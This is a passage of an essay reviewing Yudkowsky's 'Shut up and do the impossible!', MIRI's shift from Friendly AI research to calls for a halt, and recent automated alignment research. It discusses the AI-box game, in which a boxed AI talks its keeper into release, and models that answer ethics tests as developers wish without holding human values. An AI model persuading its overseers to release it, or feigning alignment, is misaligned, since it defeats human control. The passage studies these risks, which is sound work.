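On his rules page, Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than none. It is, because one true anecdote can refute a claim about everybody. But the evidence could have been stronger. The same page includes a suggestion from a reader, Hal Finney, that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how committed he was. A commenter on Datawitch's post proposed that a trusted third party read the conversation and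 report only a few facts, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe. That would answer much of Garret's objection while keeping the conversation private.

### Is the game a good example for the essay?

Yudkowsky chose the game because it looked impossible to outsiders. In comments forwarded to him from the web forum Something Awful, one poster said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. Posters there had been told that Yudkowsky had won and still couldn't see how anyone could. He calls the game "the least impossible impossibility that I have ever accomplished", and asks readers who find it merely interesting to imagine that it seems as absurd to them as it did to the forum's posters.

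Later in the essay, Yudkowsky admits that winning the AI-box experiment never seemed impossible to him. He says that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, their failure to find one doesn't mean that none exists. The experiment is a good illustration of his point that "impossible" often means only "I can't see any way to do that", but a poor illustration of the highest level of effort. The forum posters saw no way to win and didn't play, while Yudkowsky played but didn't believe the problem was impossible. In his comment under the post, he says he suspected that he had an ability he could never test in real life, and wanted to find out whether he was overestimating it.

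The only hint Yudkowsky gives about his method is that there was no very clever trick and he "just did it the hard way". He uses this to warn readers against looking for an easy way out. The warning may be sound, but readers can't learn much from the example because he kept the method secret, which he considered necessary for the game. They can learn more from public-key cryptography, because they know which assumption its inventors dropped and can look for a similar one in their own problem.

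The game does illustrate the difference between trying and setting out to win. The AI player either gets out of the box or doesn't, so a respectable attempt doesn't count as success. When Garret later played the AI himself, he reported that he had lost but "put up a good fight", and another reader reminded him that the essay was about giving up that consolation.

Yudkowsky's own losses fit the essay less neatly. He writes that he "put forth a desperate effort, and lost anyway", but a desperate effort is only the second of the four levels in his ranking. If he meant the term strictly, the losses could support his claim that desperation isn't enough. If he used it loosely and had played at the highest level, they would support his warning that people who work that way can still lose. Either result would have agreed with the essay, so the games don't test it. A test would require players to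 say before each game how they meant to approach it, and someone to compare the results over many more than five games.

The last three games also seem inconsistent with his advice to reserve this kind of effort for very special occasions, since the money tempted him into playing them. They better illustrate the harm such effort can do. His post from the day before "Shut up and do the impossible!" warned that extraordinary efforts can harm bystanders, and by his own account he came to dislike what he became during the games and to doubt that his opponents had known what they were agreeing to.

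## Does making AI safe demand this kind of effort?

Yudkowsky could win or lose an AI-box game in an evening, but he expected Friendly AI to take up his working life. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he tells readers "clearly and forthrightly" that building a Friendly AI is impossible, meaning that nobody can yet see how to do it. He also uses this claim to decide which proposals to take seriously, but he doesn't give enough support for using it that way.

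### How Friendly AI became a task

Yudkowsky at first dismissed Friendly AI as both useless and impossible. A strategy update by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) helps explain why he called it useless. He and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, nobody would need to make an AI friendly. Yudkowsky decided the assumption was false once he looked into it, and the institute turned to the problem of Friendly AI around 2003. He took up the problem because he had found it necessary, though he still had no idea how to solve it.

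*On Doing the Impossible* uses this history to explain perseverance. Yudkowsky had thought the word meant working fourteen hours a day, which he could never do. He now thinks it requires something different on each of three timescales: not running away from the problem in the first few seconds, working on it for hours, and sticking with it for years. He constantly struggles to put in the hours, but sticking with a problem for years comes naturally to him.

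Yudkowsky argues that perseverance is worthwhile because confused people misjudge how hard a problem is. Looking back, he thought he had overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem in AI. People who don't understand a problem tend to imagine that solving it would take something enormous. One man on an AI mailing list, for example, said that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars. Such a figure matches how hard the problem feels, and it lets people avoid having to understand intelligence. But their confusion reflects their own lack of understanding, and they can't tell how much work will remain once they understand the problem.

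Yudkowsky's own record is poor evidence for this. He hadn't solved the problems that had come to look easier, so he had only his own judgement that they were easier. A problem can also look easier because the person studying it has stopped noticing what makes it hard.

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend that others spend their lives this way. He writes that exceptional talent only gives a person the chance to try, and that trying puts years of their life at stake. He advises most people to "stick to the possible", and anyone who couldn't bear to lose those years to do something else.

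### Is an ordinary proposal suspect?

*Shut up and do the impossible!* argues that nobody who understands Friendly AI can see a route to it, so a proposal that seems to need only an ordinary effort has probably missed the difficulty, and people should be very suspicious of it. Yudkowsky applies this to plans for keeping an AI in a box, for building a community of AIs that is safe even though no single member can be trusted, and for "just" making an AI that does some particular thing. He says each plan has its own flaws, but that describing them would take a long time.

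Not knowing how to solve a problem is weak evidence of how much work the solution will take. Mathematicians spent twenty years failing to extend a theorem about algebraic invariants that Paul Gordan had proved by laborious calculation. In the 1880s David Hilbert did it in a few pages by a method that avoided the calculation. Mathematicians could see no way to prove Fermat's last theorem either, and that proof took more than 350 years and several new branches of mathematics. Yudkowsky's own account of confusion supports this objection, because if problems often turn out to be easier than they looked, some of them should have easy solutions.

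The more people look for a route to Friendly AI without finding one, the stronger the evidence that the problem is very hard. Suppose the problem seems equally likely to be fairly easy, with each year of one researcher's work having a 5% chance of finding a route, or very hard, with a 0.1% chance. After twenty such years without success, there is still a 27% chance that the problem is fairly easy. After two hundred, the chance is less than one in 20,000. In 2008 only a handful of people had worked on the problem, so their failure proved little. Far more people have worked on it since, but MIRI considers most of that work irrelevant to the core difficulties, and anyone who agrees will count only a small part of it as evidence.

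Suspicion is still a sensible way to limit how much attention simple answers to old questions get, because most of them are wrong, but it can't replace finding the flaw. Yudkowsky pointed out that a boxed AI might persuade its keeper to let it out, and this did more to discredit the plan to box an AI than general suspicion could.

Other people told him the work was futile whether or not the problem had a solution. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort* he recalls hearing that powerful corporations would build the first AIs and care only about profit, or that the military would build them as weapons. He wondered whether it had occurred to these people to try for something other than the default outcome. He says that if he believed what they did, he wouldn't just shrug and go on his way.

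His reply is fair, because a forecast of disaster is no reason to do nothing about it. But the people who said corporations would build the leading systems were right, and his own plan fared worse. He wanted a small, privately funded team, a "brain in a box in a basement", because he refused to rely on even 10% of people acting outside their comfort zone.

### Refusing to give odds

When people asked how likely anyone was to build a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to answer. He had solved some problems that once looked impossible, but this one was harder than any of them, and he planned to spend longer on it. The chance seemed to depend on his own choices and on things nobody had thought of yet, which made any estimate "wildly unstable".

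A commenter replied that the "outside view", which means setting aside a project's details and asking how often similar projects have succeeded, works best in such cases. This is good advice if people can agree on what counts as similar. Famous mathematical conjectures, small charities racing an industry, and efforts to make a new technology safe before it spreads would each give a different success rate.

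Even a rough range would have been useful, though. Someone who would spend thirty years on a problem for a 5% chance of success but not for a 0.5% chance needs to know which figure is closer to the truth. An unstable estimate is a reason to give a wide range and revise it often.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues have since given numbers, mostly for the risk of disaster. In 2022 he wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and that it was now close to zero. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was less definite in a 2026 Clearer Thinking interview, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, saying his figure might be 75% one day and 25% another. He doesn't spend much time refining it, because he considers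 even the lower figure unacceptable.

### From building Friendly AI to asking for a halt

The essays date from a period, about 2006 to 2012, when MIRI mainly tried to build a community of people who were good at solving problems in general. In 2013 it moved to mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason, and in 2017 it began a new research programme with more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky could see no way out "through hard work alone".

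On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post proposing that people who no longer expected humanity to survive should aim for "death with dignity". The argument was serious, though the date made some readers wonder whether he was joking. He defined dignity as whatever raises the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

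This looks like the consolation prize that the 2008 essay forbids, since it lets people succeed at something while the world ends. The unit partly avoids this problem, because an attempt made only for show doesn't change the odds and so earns nothing. The post also repeats the old warning against comforting beliefs. People who assume away one fatal obstacle after another, because they would otherwise be doomed, soon end up planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. If five such assumptions each have a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 1 in 400.

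Jeffrey Ladish accepted the goal in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* but found the framing demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still win a losing hand, and a player who is behind should play as if it will come. This advice is closer to the spirit of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, but it also invites the mistake he warned against, which is to bet everything on a way of winning that doesn't exist.

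MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. The response to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's writing in the press had persuaded its leaders that governments might act. They still thought policy "very unlikely to save us", but believed it had a better chance than anything else they knew of. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was best at research and should aim more of it at regulators and AI companies.

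In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The agreement Bourgon describes would begin with the United States and China. The two countries would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and register any linked cluster with the power of sixteen or more H100s, a widely used AI chip. At realistic speeds, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the upper limit, so inspectors could concentrate on larger sites.

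Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "learning when to lose hope is an important skill", but he didn't say how to tell when that is. MIRI's change of course can be read as applying that remark, since the institute dropped methods that weren't working but kept the aim of getting humanity through the arrival of superintelligence. Asking rival powers to stop a profitable technology is also hardly an ordinary effort. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the institute told donors it meant to try things "different from anything we've tried before".

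The change still gives up much of what the essay called for. Yudkowsky and Soares now believe that people shouldn't attempt to align a superintelligence at their current ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, leaving the problem to smarter successors. A halt also requires far more people to do something out of the ordinary than Yudkowsky was willing to count on in 2008. He hoped in the essay that an impossible problem would look less so after a year or five of study, but that hasn't happened for him and Soares. After two decades, MIRI's researchers say the field is "nowhere near" being able to give a superintelligence lasting good aims.

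### Could alignment be ordinary engineering?

Many people who work on AI safety think it is more tractable than this. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has drawn a scale of how hard the problem might be, from trivial to impossible. In between, in order of difficulty, are the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (the question in computer science of whether answers that are quick to check are also quick to find). Yudkowsky's advice is meant for problems at the impossible end. If AI safety is closer to the trivial end, ordinary efforts by thousands of competent people would be enough.

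Steam boilers once exploded often. Engineers made them safe with better valves, stronger materials, inspections and a science of heat they developed along the way. No single step required doing the impossible. AI developers can similarly test each system, correct what goes wrong and use one generation of models to help check the next. On this view, safety comes from many imperfect precautions, and Yudkowsky was wrong to expect one very hard solution.

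A more optimistic view is that alignment comes largely by default. Language models learned from human writing to use the value-laden everyday categories that worried Yudkowsky in 2008, without anyone specifying them. This removes one of the obstacles that made Friendly AI look impossible. Training can then draw on what a model has already learned about honesty and kindness, and current models mostly follow their developers' intentions.

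The models' understanding doesn't determine their goals. *The Problem* says that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. MIRI also argues that some failures will appear only once a system is powerful enough to win a conflict with people, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try". Boiler makers, by contrast, could learn from an explosion because other engineers survived it.

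Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems that are safe to test resemble future ones that won't be. If they do, ordinary engineering has a good chance of working. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Success without dignity* that "luck could be enough" should be the starting assumption, and that every improvement helps the odds. He doesn't promise that things will be fine, but argues that nobody has shown the chance of success to be so low that modest work is wasted.

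### What automated safety research has tested

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on how far ordinary effort can go when AI supplies it. AI agents worked on ten known faults, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model for about half an hour at a time and sharing their scores.

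The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults where experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

That comparison favours the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to devise an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

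The methods worked, but they were mostly conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of them had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. The range of ideas didn't widen as the scores rose. In Yudkowsky's terms, this was closer to a desperate effort than an extraordinary one.

Chen and colleagues also tried having one model align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about sixty hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which raised that version's score to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was working towards that same audit, and the two models were close in ability, so the result is weak evidence about aligning a far smarter model.

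The study covers faults that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they point out that agents have no score to improve when a fault is rare or unknown. MIRI's argument is about rare or unknown faults, so the study makes ordinary methods look more promising but doesn't refute that argument.

Research on unmeasured faults depends on judging which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree 77% of the time, even though the researchers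 had talked through their disagreements and the test kept only judgements they felt strongly about.

One reader of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. If MIRI is right that most of the field is working on the wrong questions, a model could score well by repeating the field's mistakes.

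### The personal cost

Yudkowsky warns about living this way. He writes that persevering through difficulties "does keep things difficult" and that there are easier ways to win respect. He advises anyone who can reduce the strain to do so, since there is nothing heroic about making an effort harder than it has to be. But he also describes the highest level of effort as moving forward through concrete, and readers may remember that image better than the advice to make it easier.

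They may then start to treat suffering as a sign that they are trying hard enough. The pseudonymous writer alkjash describes this mistake in the 2020 essay "Pain is not the unit of effort". As a child, alkjash studied mathematics in the evenings under a mother who took signs of fatigue as proof of effort. If the child looked happy for long, she added more hours. alkjash advises that if something hurts, you are probably doing it wrong. Yudkowsky's distinction between trying and winning supports this, because someone who measures effort by pain can succeed at trying without solving the problem.

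Karnofsky, in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, goes further and rejects the heroic attitude itself. He is writing about large, ill-defined questions, such as which charity does the most good, where nobody can tell how much work remains. In GiveWell's first year he and his colleague worked through the night trying to publish recommendations on five causes by Thanksgiving. The first appeared in December and the last in about May. He thinks they missed the deadline because they had no idea how much there was to do, and that working harder wouldn't have changed that.

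Karnofsky recommends shrinking from a problem that seems impossible and returning another day, perhaps to solve a different one, even though it is tempting to stare the problem down and "DO IT ANYWAY". He compares good work to jogging, and aims to make some progress on 95% of days and in every week. He thinks people who want to save the world should keep normal hours, take holidays and expect to be about as virtuous as anyone else in a demanding job.

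His advice about pace suits alignment research well, because the work may take decades and exhausted people are bad at noticing their mistakes. His advice to change the question is riskier there. A charity evaluator who can't identify the best charities can honestly publish a list of the best ones by certain imperfect criteria, but a developer who can't make a superintelligence safe gains nothing by showing that it meets such criteria, unless they happen to be the ones that matter. Researchers can work on smaller questions along the way, as long as nobody treats the answers as sufficient reason to build a superintelligence.

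Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had deliberately borrowed against his future while the odds of survival seemed near even, had burned himself out to some degree, and didn't regret it. By his own arithmetic, that was the time to do it, because doubling the odds adds about 17 percentage points to a 50% chance of survival but only about one point to a 1% chance. By then he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.
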